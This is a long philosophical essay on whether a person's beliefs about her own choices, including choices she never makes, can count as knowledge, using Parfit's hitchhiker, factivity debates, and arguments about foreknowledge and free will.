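# Whether a belief that one's own choice makes false can be knowledge, and how to reason about choices one will not make

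## Beliefs about one's own conduct, and how a policy can make them false

People hold beliefs about their own conduct. A woman may believe that she will vote on Thursday, or that she would hand in a wallet if she found one in the street. Unlike the weather, what she will or would do depends on her, even if she never finds a wallet. Her way of acting can therefore make these beliefs true or false.

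Several fields study such beliefs. Epistemologists ask whether anyone can know what she will do or would do, and on what basis. Philosophers of action ask how a person can know her choice while she is still making it. Game theorists have to account for beliefs about moves that no player makes, because a player often avoids a move based on what she believes would follow it. Logicians study agents that reason about their own programs. Such an agent may need to work out what would happen if it did something, even after proving that it will not do it.

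### Belief, knowledge and policy

A belief is true if things are as the believer takes them to be, and false otherwise. Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers write as numbers between 0 and 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), an agent that thinks a claim slightly more likely than not has a degree of belief of 0.6.

Knowledge requires more than true belief. Someone who correctly guesses the capital of Mongolia has a true belief but does not know the answer, and philosophers have long disagreed about what the guesser lacks. They agree much more widely on factivity, the principle that a person can know only what is true, though some dispute it. If factivity holds, a person whose way of acting makes her belief false does not know what she believes, however good her evidence was.

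The LessWrong post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* argues that a person's actions are part of reality, like snow or rain, so her beliefs about them can be accurate or inaccurate even when she decides whether they come true. Her belief "I will go to the beach this evening" is true if she goes and false if she does not. It could turn out false because a tsunami closes the beach, she catches a cold, or she doesn't feel like going when evening comes.

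That seems right about the beach, where anyone can check the belief once evening comes. But the woman never finds the wallet, so there is never a time when anyone can check her belief about it. If that belief is true or false at all, something other than her actual behaviour with wallets must make it so.

The natural candidate is her policy. An agent's *information state* is everything it has observed and believes when it acts. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every information state the agent could be in, including those that never occur. A night watchman's policy might assign "telephone the police" to the state of hearing the alarm and "finish the round" to the state of hearing nothing. Even if the alarm never sounds in thirty years, his policy still assigns "telephone the police" to hearing it. An information state or situation that does not occur is a *counterfactual state*.

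A policy in this sense describes how the agent would act, even if the agent has made no resolution and could not state a rule. The agent can be wrong about it. The watchman may sincerely believe that he would telephone the police when he would actually hide in a cupboard. Decision theorists care about what an agent would do in situations that never arise, because other people can act on it. *coherent care*, an essay on what makes a decision problem well posed, treats policies as functions from observations to actions, and it allows a predictor to ask what an agent would do on seeing something that the agent never sees.

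### Two ways to read "if"

A belief about a counterfactual state has the form "if I were in that situation, I would do this", and "if" has more than one meaning. Logicians often use the *material conditional*, in which "if A then B" means "not A, or B". The sentence is then false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false, whatever B is.

A *counterfactual conditional*, which English marks with "would", has the form "if A were the case, B would be the case". Unlike a material conditional, it is not made true by the falsity of A. An example adapted from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) shows the difference. A woman may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both, and she picks up the $100. The sentence "if she picks up the $1 bill, she becomes a millionaire" is true as a material conditional because she does not pick up the $1 bill. It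 is false as a counterfactual because with the $1 bill she would have been $99 poorer, not a millionaire.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also use the two bills to show that learning of an act can be evidence of a good outcome even when the act itself would cause a bad one. If one learned that a sensible person had picked up the $1 bill, one would probably infer that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. The news would therefore be evidence that she had profited, although taking the $1 bill would, as things actually stand, have brought a loss.

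No other truth table would repair the material reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with two sentences about Janis Joplin, a singer who mocked consumerism and died in 1970. It is true that if she were alive today, she would metabolize food. According to the entry, it is false that if she were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz. Both sentences are built from false parts, since she is not alive, does not metabolize food and does not drive a Mercedes, so any truth table would assign them the same truth value.

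The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the if-clause of a counterfactual can be true. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a doctor who reasons that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have had exactly the symptoms he has now, and who offers this as a reason to think that he did swallow it. So a person can ask what she would do in a situation without knowing whether she will be in it.

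### The hitchhiker

A policy can matter even if the situation it applies to never arises. The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver a great reward to take him home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

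Later writers put the traveller's life at risk and specified the fare. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the traveller is about to die of thirst, the driver is an expert at reading faces, and the fare is $100, which the traveller would withdraw from a cash machine in town. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000, count death in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000, and let the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy.

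Take the $100 fare with the other two figures, and suppose that the driver is right about 99 travellers in 100, whichever policy they have. A traveller whose policy is to pay gets the ride 99 times in 100 and hands over $100 each time; once in 100 the driver misjudges her and leaves her to die. Her expected loss is

0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,099.

A traveller whose policy is to keep the money loses nothing in the rare case where she fools the driver, and her life in the rest:

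0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

The driver does not have to be nearly this accurate. With these sums, the paying policy does better if the driver is right more than about 50.0025% of the time. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes the same point without the arithmetic, noting that even a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces gives the traveller something to worry about. Once she has reached town, however, the traveller is $100 better off if she walks away, and decision theorists disagree about whether she should. The question of knowledge concerns what she believes about herself while she is still in the desert.

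In Parfit's version, the traveller is right about what he will do. Parfit considers the objection that the traveller could simply decide to keep his promise, since deciding to would get him home. Parfit replies that the traveller cannot decide to do "what I know that I shall not do". To make the decision, the traveller must believe that he will stop being never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that he would not believe this unless it was true. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly assume that their travellers are clever enough to know what they would do on arrival.

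Without that assumption, a traveller may sincerely believe that she would pay the $100 when her policy is to keep it. In the desert, faint and grateful, she imagines herself paying at the cash machine, but once safe in town she would think about the $100 and keep it. A wiki article with the same title as Arbital's, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, describes the traveller as running a model of her future decision procedure to predict what she will do. In these terms, her model returns "pay" although the procedure itself returns "keep".

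In this version a lie detector would pass her, because she isn't lying, so the driver has to judge how she would act and not only whether she means what she says. Arbital's driver comes closer to doing this. He asks whether she has really thought through what she will do, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will probably think another in the city, and he watches her face as she answers. Suppose he judges her policy correctly despite her good intentions, and drives off.

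She believes that she would pay if she reached town, but she never gets there. On the material reading her belief is true, because "either I do not reach town, or I pay" is true whenever she does not reach town. But "either I do not reach town, or I keep the money" is then true for the same reason, so this reading cannot be what she has in mind when she assures the driver that she would pay. On the counterfactual reading her belief is false, because her policy is to keep the money if she reaches town. She will never find this out, since she never gets to the point of choosing whether to pay, and she may well die believing that she was honest and the driver misjudged her.

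### Three beliefs that look alike

"Her policy makes her belief false" describes the hitchhiker well enough, but it also describes two other situations, and arguments about one of the three often do not apply to the others.

The hitchhiker now holds a belief about what she would do in a counterfactual state. Her holding it does not help make it false, because a traveller with the same policy and no opinion about her own honesty would also keep the $100.

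A useful comparison is a man who runs for the 8.15 train whenever he believes he will miss it, and always catches it when he runs. On mornings without that belief he strolls, and sometimes misses it. His is a *self-falsifying belief*, one that is false whenever he holds it, because holding it leads him to act against it. The case involves no counterfactual state, since the morning and the train are both real. The opposite is a *self-fulfilling belief*, which is true whenever the agent holds it, because holding it leads the agent to act in line with it. The post about the beach quotes the plausible example that someone who believes deep down that she is confident will be confident.

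One belief can be of both sorts. Imagine a traveller who is sure of her honesty and so offers her driver no pledge. If she had doubted herself, she would have left her watch as a pledge and then paid to get it back. Without the pledge, nothing would hold her to her word in town. Her belief is about a counterfactual state, and holding it has helped make it false.

The remaining situation involves a belief held inside a counterfactual state. Parfit's traveller, stranded in the desert, believes that he never does what will be worse for him, and he is right. Suppose that the driver had taken him home and that he had paid. If he still believed this, he would be mistaken. His actual belief in the desert is true, however, so factivity gives no reason to deny that it is knowledge. Any doubt must rest on something else, such as the thought that he could have acted in a way that would have made the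 belief false.

Beliefs in counterfactual states are awkward to model as well as to describe. Tarbush, an economist at Oxford, reworked a well-known theorem on whether people can agree to disagree. The standard models of information could not meaningfully express some of the assumptions behind an earlier version of the theorem, so Tarbush used models that include beliefs at counterfactual states.

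Parfit's traveller also has difficulty working out what would happen if he paid. Paying would be worse for him, so if he keeps his true belief that he never does what is worse for himself, his supposition is contradictory and nothing sensible follows from it. If he gives up the belief, he is supposing that he is a different sort of man, perhaps one the driver would have picked up.

The same choice also arises in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to discuss a problem Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. An agent is making sure that no fire starts, and she will strike a match only if it is wet. The match in her hand is dry, so she does not strike it. If we keep the dryness of the match fixed, it would have lit had she struck it. If we instead keep her policy fixed, the match would have been wet and would not have lit, which the encyclopedia describes as the intuitive answer.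 She may know both that the match is dry and that she has this policy, but she cannot keep both fixed while supposing that she strikes the match.

So which of these beliefs about one's own conduct can be knowledge? And when an agent supposes that it acts differently than it does, which of the things it knows may it keep fixed?

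## Can a false belief about what one would do be knowledge?

The argument that the traveller in the desert does not know she would pay the driver is short:

1. A person can know only what is true.
2. The traveller's policy settles what she would do if she reached town.
3. She believes that she would pay, and her policy is to keep the money.
4. So she does not know that she would pay.

Steps 2 and 3 imply that her belief is false, so by step 1 it isn't knowledge, however good her evidence is. She can avoid this conclusion only by denying one of the three premises, and some of those denials would leave her no better off.

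### Can a person know something false?

Philosophers seldom defend the first premise, because most of them find it obvious. When they do, they often point out that "She knows that it is raining, but it isn't" sounds contradictory. Hazlett argues in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge* that this defence fails. In his best-known example, a speaker says that everyone knew that stress caused ulcers, until doctors in the 1980s showed that bacteria cause them. People readily accept such sentences. Hazlett takes this as evidence, though not conclusive, that the sentences can be true, and so that "know" can apply to falsehoods.

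Hazlett then has to explain why "know" usually does convey truth. He gives the example of a local who tells a motorist that there is a gas station around the corner. The motorist infers that it is open, but the local has not said so, and the remark is still true if the station has shut for repairs. Philosophers call what a speaker conveys without strictly saying it a *conversational implicature*. Hazlett thinks that "know" often conveys truth in this way. If a detective asks what the FBI has found out about a bomb, and a colleague answers that they know it was homemade, the answer would be irrelevant unless the colleague also thought it was homemade. A lecturer on the history of medicine who says what doctors "knew" about ulcers does not convey that they were right, because her audience is asking what doctors used to think.

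If Hazlett is right, someone who tells the traveller's story afterwards might truly say, "She knew she would pay, though in fact she would have kept every cent." Hazlett suspects that the genuine examples of such sentences describe something false that seemed obvious, as the traveller's honesty did to her.

That sentence can also be heard as describing things from her point of view. In *Some telling examples* (1997), a paper on the verb "tell" that predates Hazlett's first paper on the subject (2010), Holton observed that one can say that a man gave a woman a ring studded with diamonds, but that they turned out to be glass. Nobody concludes that some diamonds are glass. The speaker describes the stones as the man saw them, which Holton called *protagonist projection*. Hannon, in *‘Knows’ Entails Truth*, uses it to explain Hazlett's examples. On this account, the sentence about the traveller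 is natural to say but false. Hazlett answers that projection works only if speaker and hearer both realise that the words are literally false. Everyone knows that diamonds are not made of glass, but he doubts that ordinary speakers know that nobody can know a falsehood.

Buckwalter (2014), in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, put the question to ordinary speakers in five experiments. The first asked participants whether the sentence about ulcers meant that everyone thought they knew or really did know. By Hazlett's account, the great majority chose "thought they knew". Hazlett replies that they may have taken the question to be about ulcers rather than people's states of mind. Someone who has to choose between "there really was a gas station" and "the local misled you" will choose the second, even though the gas station exists. He also points out that participants split about evenly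 over a similar sentence with "learned", though he admits that he cannot explain the difference.

*Mythology of the Factive* (Turri 2011) explains the ulcer sentence without projection. Turri takes it to mean that some people knew that stress caused some ulcers, and that the doctors then proved that bacteria cause some. On this reading the sentence is true and "knew" still requires truth. No such reading will help the traveller, because she would not pay any part of the fare. Turri also changes the bomb story. Two terrorist moles built the bomb in a sophisticated facility and tricked the FBI into a well-supported belief that it was homemade. Each mole knows this and knows that the other does too. If one now tells the other that the FBI knows the bomb was homemade, the remark cannot mislead anyone, yet it still sounds false, and Hazlett's appeal to implicature does not explain why.

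Turri's other argument applies more directly to the traveller. Even people who accept that everyone "knew" stress caused ulcers do not say that everyone knew *it was true* that stress caused them. If "knows" and "knows it is true" express the same concept, then "knows" requires truth. If they express different concepts, epistemologists can study the second, and we can restate the argument about the traveller in terms of it, since she does not know it is true that she would pay. Hazlett could accept this because, as Hannon points out, Hazlett's thesis concerns the ordinary verb and leaves open whether knowledge itself requires truth.

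More recent evidence suggests that people use "know" loosely. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, posted the abstract of a lecture by Helen Fischer on an experiment with 1,295 participants in the United States. They judged whether someone "knows" various claims about climate change or astrophysics, while Fischer varied whether the claim was true, how strongly the person believed it and how well the person could justify it. More than half said the person knew a false claim if the belief was strong, but only about a quarter said the person knew a true and strongly justified claim if the belief was weak. By that standard, the traveller only needs to be sure that she would pay in order to know it. But the driver wants to know whether he would get his money, and he cannot learn that from how sure she is.

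A more serious challenge to factivity comes from within epistemology. Turri and Buckwalter, who had both defended the principle, argued in 2020 that people can know approximations that are strictly false, for example that it is 75°F outside when it is 75.1°F. Otherwise, they said, much of what people ordinarily take themselves to know would not be knowledge. Bricker (2021), in *Knowing Falsely*, shares their conclusion but doubts this example, because someone who says "75" probably believes only that it is about 75, which is true. He prefers evidence from perception, such as a 2001 experiment by Sheth and Shimojo in which people used a computer mouse to point to where a target had briefly appeared. They systematically pointed too close to the centre of their gaze. The errors were small, typically on the order of single degrees, so Bricker thinks that beliefs resting on such perceptions can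 be slightly false and still be knowledge. His argument might show that a traveller's belief that she would hand over exactly $100 is knowledge when she would really hand over $99.50, but it cannot show this if she would hand over nothing.

Cases of "knowledge from falsehood" are not exceptions to factivity, because the belief said to be knowledge is true. Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, discuss a woman who miscounts the 52 people in a room as 53 and infers that there are fewer than 100. Some philosophers say that she knows this conclusion although she inferred it from a false premise, but nobody claims that she knows there are 53 people.

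Hofmann and Kohl deny that she needs the false premise. She knows that her count came to 53, and she knows that her counts in such a setting can be off by about five in either direction. Those two truths are enough for the conclusion. They add that a falsehood cannot be evidence. Anyone who thinks knowledge can rest on a false premise must also explain why it doesn't in Gettier cases, where a person infers something true from a justified but false belief and seems to be right only by luck.

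The traveller could reason in the same way. From "I would pay him $100" she infers "I would pay him less than $200", which is true, since she would pay him nothing. If she relies only on faith in her own honesty, she seems to be right by luck. If she also knows that her bank account holds $150 and that she could not raise more, she can know the conclusion from that, and her mistake about her honesty no longer matters. Hofmann and Kohl call this knowledge *despite* falsehood. She does not know in either case that she would pay.

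### Is there a truth about what she would do?

A policy describes how an agent would act, so the second premise can hardly be false if the traveller has a policy that covers reaching town. But one may doubt that she has such a policy. If she never leaves the desert, it is not obvious what would make it true that she would keep the money if she reached town.

Perhaps the traveller's brain and character, or an artificial agent's program, yield one act for each information state. What she would do in town is then a fact about her as she is now. For an artificial agent, one could in principle discover this fact without driving it anywhere, by running a copy of its program on the input "safe in town, driver asking for his money". (Abram Demski and Jessica Taylor, who write about agents that reason about their own programs, have discussed whether there are facts of this kind even about a program.)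 On this view, there is a fact about what the traveller would do, and her belief about it is false.

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 gave accounts of counterfactuals that do not require a program. Both used *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have gone. Roughly, "if she reached town, she would pay" is true if she pays in the closest world where she reaches town, meaning the one most like the actual world.

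It is not obvious which world that is. She is still in the desert because the driver correctly judged that she would not pay, so there are at least two ways she could have reached town. Either the driver misjudges her and she keeps the money, or she is a different sort of person and pays. The first is closer to the actual world on Lewis's later account of similarity, from 1979. On that account, the closest world generally keeps the past as it was until shortly before the supposition comes true, then departs from it slightly to bring the supposition about. Changing how the driver reads one expression is a smaller departure than changing her character, so her belief is false on this account as well.

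The other answer is tempting because it fits a different kind of conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've". Someone who thinks Oswald acted alone can accept the first, since somebody shot Kennedy, and reject the second. Similarly, if the traveller's friend knows how good the driver is but not whether he took her, the friend can reasonably say, "If she reached town, she paid", but it doesn't follow that she would have paid if he had taken her.

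Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, held that God knows what every person would freely do in any circumstances, including those that never arise. In a 1977 paper, Robert Adams denied that there are such truths about free choices and asked what could make them true. In one of his examples, from the Bible, David is in the town of Keilah and asks God whether Saul would come after him there. He hears that Saul would, and leaves, so Saul never comes. Logic does not require that Saul would have come, and if he was free, no cause would have compelled him. Saul's intentions and character support only the claim that he would *probably* have come, because a free man can change his mind or act out of character.

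If Adams is right and the traveller's choice would be free in his sense, then it is not true that she would pay or that she would keep the money, so the second premise fails. She still doesn't know that she would pay, because one can know only truths. The driver can know at most that she would probably keep the money.

Ordinary talk counts against Adams. People readily say what a baker would have done if a customer had asked for a loaf, and most people think that bakers are free. Adams can reply that people need only mean "almost certainly would". Alvin Plantinga, who defended Molina's position, replied that he found it clearer that some claims about what people would freely do could be true than that something else must make them true. That reply leaves open how the traveller, who is not God, could find out which ones are true. Adams's argument does not apply if the traveller's character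 leaves only one outcome possible, but whether her choice can still be free in that case is a much older dispute.

A policy may also change before the occasion for it arrives. A fever on the way to town might leave her more soft-hearted, so that she would respond differently to exactly the same observations and beliefs. Her policy would not change if the driver instead showed her a photograph of his daughter and this moved her to pay, because it already covers what she would do in town with that information. What she would do in town therefore depends on the policy she would have when she got there. If her policy in the desert is to keep the money and the fever would have changed it, her belief that she would pay is true, even though a driver who read her present policy correctly would predict wrongly. It is hard to credit her with knowledge, though, because she holds the belief out of a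 good opinion of herself, and it is true because of an illness she knows nothing about.

Turri discusses a similar-looking case from a story in the film *Schindler's List*. A thief throws himself down before an emperor, knowing that he is going to die, and the emperor pardons him. Turri suggests that "going to" can report what the emperor fully intended at that moment, and that this report was true even though he relented. In the same way, a traveller who says "I'm going to pay you" may know something true about her present intention and still not pay. Elizabeth Anscombe insisted that an intention is not a forecast, but the driver has to judge whether he would be paid.

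### A traveller who would probably pay

So far the traveller's policy has specified a single act for when she reaches town. Suppose instead that a chance process in her would decide at the cash machine whether she pays, and that she would pay with probability 0.9. A driver who cared only about the average return would value her promise at 0.9 × $100 = $90, and might gladly take her. She believes that she would pay. The third premise, as stated, is now false, because her policy is no longer to keep the money.

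Whether her belief is true depends on the account of counterfactuals. If her policy determines the truth, it determines only that she would have a 0.9 chance of paying. On Lewis's account, she pays in some of the closest worlds where she reaches town and keeps the money in others, so it is false that she would pay and also false that she would keep it. Stalnaker held that either she would pay or she would keep it, but that nothing determines which when several worlds tie for closest. Adams would allow only that she would probably pay. None of these accounts makes it definitely true that she would pay, but she can know that she probably would, and she may even know the probability if she has watched herself closely enough.

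Fred Dretske's definition of information, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leads to the same conclusion. A state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the state and the background conditions, is 1. The traveller's policy therefore does not carry the information that she would pay, even if the probability that she would pay is 0.999.

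A similar puzzle arises about lotteries. Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and a single winner, and believes before the draw that her ticket will lose. She is right with probability 0.999999, yet many philosophers deny that she knows it. In a similar example from Hazlett, Laura bets heavily on 27 at roulette, and an onlooker remarks that she doesn't know the ball will land there: "How could she?" The onlooker doesn't know that it will miss, either, even though on a wheel with 37 pockets it misses 27 with probability 36/37, or about 0.973, which is higher than the traveller's 0.9.

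Combining such beliefs shows what is wrong with calling them knowledge. Suppose the traveller believes of each of ten rides that she would pay for it, and each payment has an independent 0.9 chance of happening. The chance that she would pay for all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If she knew each of the ten things and could put together what she knows, she would know something that is probably false. The result is worse for the lottery. If long odds were enough for someone to know that each losing ticket would lose, they would have the same ground for believing that the winning ticket would lose, and the million beliefs together would imply that nobody wins.

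The ticket holder is still better placed than the traveller in one respect, because the draw takes place and her belief that her ticket will lose almost certainly turns out to be true. If it does, and she still did not know it, she lacked something other than truth. The traveller never reaches the cash machine, so the chance process never runs. On Lewis's account or Adams's, her belief that she would pay is not true, although the two situations may feel much the same to her.

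A probability of 0.9 can also come from the circumstances. Suppose a traveller always pays if the driver walks to the cash machine with her and never pays if he waits in the car, and nine drivers in ten walk with their passengers. Her choice involves no chance process. If this driver always walks with his passengers, she would pay him, and she can know that she would if she knows his habit and her own. Someone who knows only that nine in ten such rides end in payment is in the ticket holder's position.

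### Which denials would help her

Denying the first premise would let people call the original traveller's belief knowledge, but it would not make the belief more accurate. If someone told the driver that she knew she would pay, but used "know" in a sense that was compatible with her keeping the money, he would have no reason to unlock the door.

Adams's denial of the second premise does not support her claim either, because if that premise is false, there is no fact for her to know. The same is true if she instead adopts a policy of paying with probability 0.9, provided Lewis is right about chance. She could believe only "I would probably pay", which may be knowledge but is weaker than her original belief.

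Her belief could be knowledge only if it is true after all. Either her policy would have changed by the time she arrived, or the description of her was wrong and she would have paid in the circumstances she would have met. Even then she needs good grounds for her belief, which the traveller with the fever lacks. A traveller who has good grounds and would pay is still able to keep the money when she reaches town, but being able to keep it does not make her belief false.

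## Does the power to choose otherwise take away knowledge of one's choice?

A woman is walking to a village inn, where she has promised to meet her sister for lunch. The path forks, with the inn to the left and a lake down to the right. Over breakfast she believed that she would turn left, and at noon she does. She had good grounds for the belief, since she knew her plans and usually keeps to them. But the day is hot, she has her swimming things in her bag, and nothing stops her from turning right.

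One might argue that this last fact takes away her knowledge:

1. She was able to turn right.
2. If she had turned right, it would have been false that she would turn left.
3. So what she believed could have been false.
4. What a person knows cannot be false.
5. So she did not know that she would turn left.

If this argument were sound, hardly anyone would ever know what they or other people would freely do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* describes a similar argument that runs in the other direction. If a wife knows today that her husband will choose tea rather than coffee tomorrow, it seems he will be unable to choose coffee. Both arguments assume that nobody can know what a person will do if that person can do something else.

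### Where "necessarily" belongs

The mistake is in step 4, which has two readings:

- Necessarily, if she knows that she will turn left, then she will turn left.
- If she knows that she will turn left, then she will necessarily turn left.

Factivity gives only the claim that, necessarily, if she knows she will turn left, she will turn left. This rules out her knowing that she will turn left and then turning right. The argument depends on a different claim, that if she knows she will turn left, she necessarily will, which would make it impossible for her to turn right. If K stands for her knowing it, L for her turning left and □ for "necessarily", the first claim is □(K → L) and the second is K → □L. Logicians call confusing the two a scope error, because they differ in how much of the sentence "necessarily" governs. Similarly, it is necessary that if a man is a bachelor, he is unmarried,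 but it doesn't follow that bachelors are unable to marry.

Plantinga (1986), in *On Ockham's Way Out*, finds this distinction in Thomas Aquinas, whose example was Socrates sitting. If someone sees Socrates sitting, it follows that he is sitting, but not that he had to sit. He could have stood, and then nobody would have seen him sitting.

Correcting this error defeats the argument about the walker but leaves a stronger one, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the correction removes the whole conflict between foreknowledge and free choice. We can validly get from □(K → L) to □L if we also have □K, that is, if her knowledge is necessary. Her knowledge is not logically necessary, but by noon what she knew at breakfast is in the past, and nobody can do anything about the past. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, called past events "now necessary" in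 this sense, and he argued that whatever necessarily follows from them is now necessary too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* calls this last assumption the "transfer of necessity principle". So if the walker knew at breakfast that she would turn left, it seems that by noon she can no longer avoid turning left.

### Jones and his lawn

Edwards was writing about God's knowledge, and so was Nelson Pike, who published the best-known modern version of the argument in 1965. Pike assumed that God is essentially omniscient, meaning that God could not exist and hold a false belief. Suppose that Jones mowed his lawn last Saturday. Then God believed eighty years earlier that Jones would mow it. According to Pike, if Jones was able to refrain, he was able to do something that would have brought about one of three things:

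- God held a false belief eighty years ago.
- God did not hold the belief that he held eighty years ago.
- God did not exist eighty years ago, because whoever held that belief was mistaken and so was not God.

Pike argued that Jones could have had none of these powers. God's essential omniscience rules out the false belief, and the other two would require the past to have been different. So Jones could not have refrained from mowing his lawn, and he did not mow it voluntarily.

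This argument does not contain the scope error. As Pendergraft explains in *Nelson Pike’s Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*, Pike allowed that what Jones would do and what God believed about it were both contingent. Pike claimed only that Jones lacked the power to do anything else.

Pike also did not think the argument applied to ordinary knowledge. If Smith correctly believed that Jones would act in a certain way, Jones still had the ability to make Smith's belief false, though he didn't use it. In Pendergraft's terms, this ability is unexercised, but it would be unexercisable if the belief were God's, because God's true belief, unlike Smith's, could not have been false. So even if Pike's argument about God succeeds, a walker who correctly believes she will turn left is still able to turn right.

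Plantinga replies to the claim that Jones could not have brought it about that God did not hold a belief that God in fact held. If God is never wrong, Jones's ability to refrain implies only that Jones could have done something such that, had he done it, God would have held a different belief. This does not require Jones to make God both hold a belief and not hold it, as the wording of the claim may suggest. Jones also does not need the power to make false a belief that God held, since God would not have held it if Jones had been going to refrain.

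The main objection is that even this more modest power is a power over the past. *Pike's Ockhamism* calls the principle behind this objection the "fixed past constraint", which says that nobody can ever act in such a way that the past would have been different. Unrestricted, this principle is too strong. John Saunders, replying to Pike in 1966, pointed out that Caesar was assassinated 2,009 years before Saunders wrote his paper. That is a fact about Caesar's death, but it would not have been a fact if Saunders had written the paper a year later. Philosophers call such facts *soft*, because they are partly about something later, and call facts solely about the past *hard*. Plantinga follows William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher, in holding that God's past knowledge of what people will do is not strictly about the past.

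Pike thought that what someone believed eighty years ago is a hard fact, whoever the believer was. He added that if God's beliefs are an exception, perhaps they aren't really beliefs. This is a serious problem for the reply, because a past belief seems to be wholly in the past, unlike the interval between Caesar's death and Saunders's paper, which ended only when the paper was written.

The walker can accept everything Pike says about belief. What she believed at breakfast is a hard fact, and nothing she does at the fork can change it. Whether her belief was knowledge is a soft fact, because it depends partly on which way she turns at noon. If she had turned right, she could have had the same belief at breakfast, but it would have been false. Turning right would not have required any power over what she thought that morning. So Edwards's argument fails for her, because at noon it is still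 open whether her breakfast belief was knowledge.

### Could she easily have been wrong?

Her ability to turn right might still matter indirectly, by showing that her belief was true only by luck. Epistemologists have proposed two conditions on knowledge to exclude luck. Robert Nozick proposed *sensitivity* in 1981. A person's belief is sensitive if she would not have held it had it been false. Ernest Sosa and others later preferred *safety*. A person's belief is safe if she could not easily have held it on the same basis and been wrong.

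Sensitivity requires that in the closest possible worlds where the walker turns right, however far they are from the actual world, she does not believe that she will turn left. Safety requires that there is no world close to the actual one where she turns right after believing, on the same basis, that she will turn left.

Suppose that the walker is never late and that the lake doesn't tempt her. She would have turned right only if something very odd had happened on the way, which she would not have expected at breakfast. Her belief at breakfast that she will turn left is therefore safe, because the worlds in which she turns right are remote. But it is not sensitive, because she still holds it in those worlds.

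Now suppose she is impulsive and would have gone to the lake if the breeze at the fork had been slightly warmer. At breakfast she does not suspect this. Her belief is true, but it is neither safe nor sensitive, since she could easily have held the same belief and gone swimming.

Suppose instead that she is just as torn between lunch and the lake, but decides at breakfast and always does what she has decided. She could easily have chosen the lake, but then she would have believed, correctly, that she would turn right. Her actual belief is therefore both safe and sensitive, even though the worlds in which she turns right are close.

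| | She would still have believed "left" | She would have believed "right" |
|---|---|---|
| **She could easily have turned right** | Neither safe nor sensitive | Safe and sensitive |
| **She could not easily have turned right** | Safe but not sensitive | Safe and sensitive |

She is able to turn right in all four cases, so this ability alone cannot make her belief unsafe. Her belief is unsafe only if she could easily have turned right without expecting to.

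Many people's beliefs about their own conduct are like those of the woman who is never late, so it matters which condition is right about her. In Sosa's example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is not sensitive. Most people would say that he knows where the bag is going. If they are right, sensitivity is too strict a condition for knowledge, and the woman who is never late can know that she will turn left.

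### What would have been different if she had turned right

The table's columns depend on what the walker would have believed at breakfast if she had turned right at noon. The answer varies because people understand "if she had turned right" in different ways.

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, illustrates this with two people on a high roof with no safety net below. One says that if the other were to jump, she would die. The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net. Neither seems to have said anything false. The first speaker holds fixed that there is no net and considers what jumping would cause. The second holds fixed that she wants to live and works back to what would have had to happen before she jumped. Philosophers call the second reading *backtracking* because it implies that the past would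 have been different if she had jumped.

On the causal reading, the walker's turn at noon did not influence what she believed at breakfast, so if she had turned right, she would still have believed that she would turn left, and her belief is not sensitive. On a backtracking reading, we may reason that, since she keeps to her plans, she would have turned right only if she had planned to swim, and then she would have believed that she would turn right. Her belief is then sensitive, although only our reading of the question has changed. The choice of reading affects safety less, because safety concerns any world that could easily have come about, including worlds in which her breakfast went differently.

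Defenders of sensitivity have a good reason to choose the backtracking reading. A forecaster may believe on excellent evidence that it will rain tomorrow, but tomorrow's weather does not cause her belief. If we keep everything up to today fixed and suppose tomorrow is dry, she still believes it will rain. On the causal reading, then, almost no prediction could be sensitive, and requiring sensitivity would rule out people's knowledge of the future in general, not just of their own choices.

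Determinism adds a complication. If the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together fix everything that happens, then it seems that, had the walker turned right, either something would have broken an actual law or the initial state would have been different. David Lewis accepted a small violation of law shortly before the choice, which leaves her breakfast as it was. Cian Dorr instead accepts a different past all the way back, but the differences might be too small to notice until she nears the fork, so it does not follow that she would have had a different belief at breakfast. Gallow finds both answers hard to accept, since the walker's choice seems to have no influence over the laws or the initial state. Gallow's account keeps the laws and the initial state as they are, but gives up a standard rule for combining counterfactuals.

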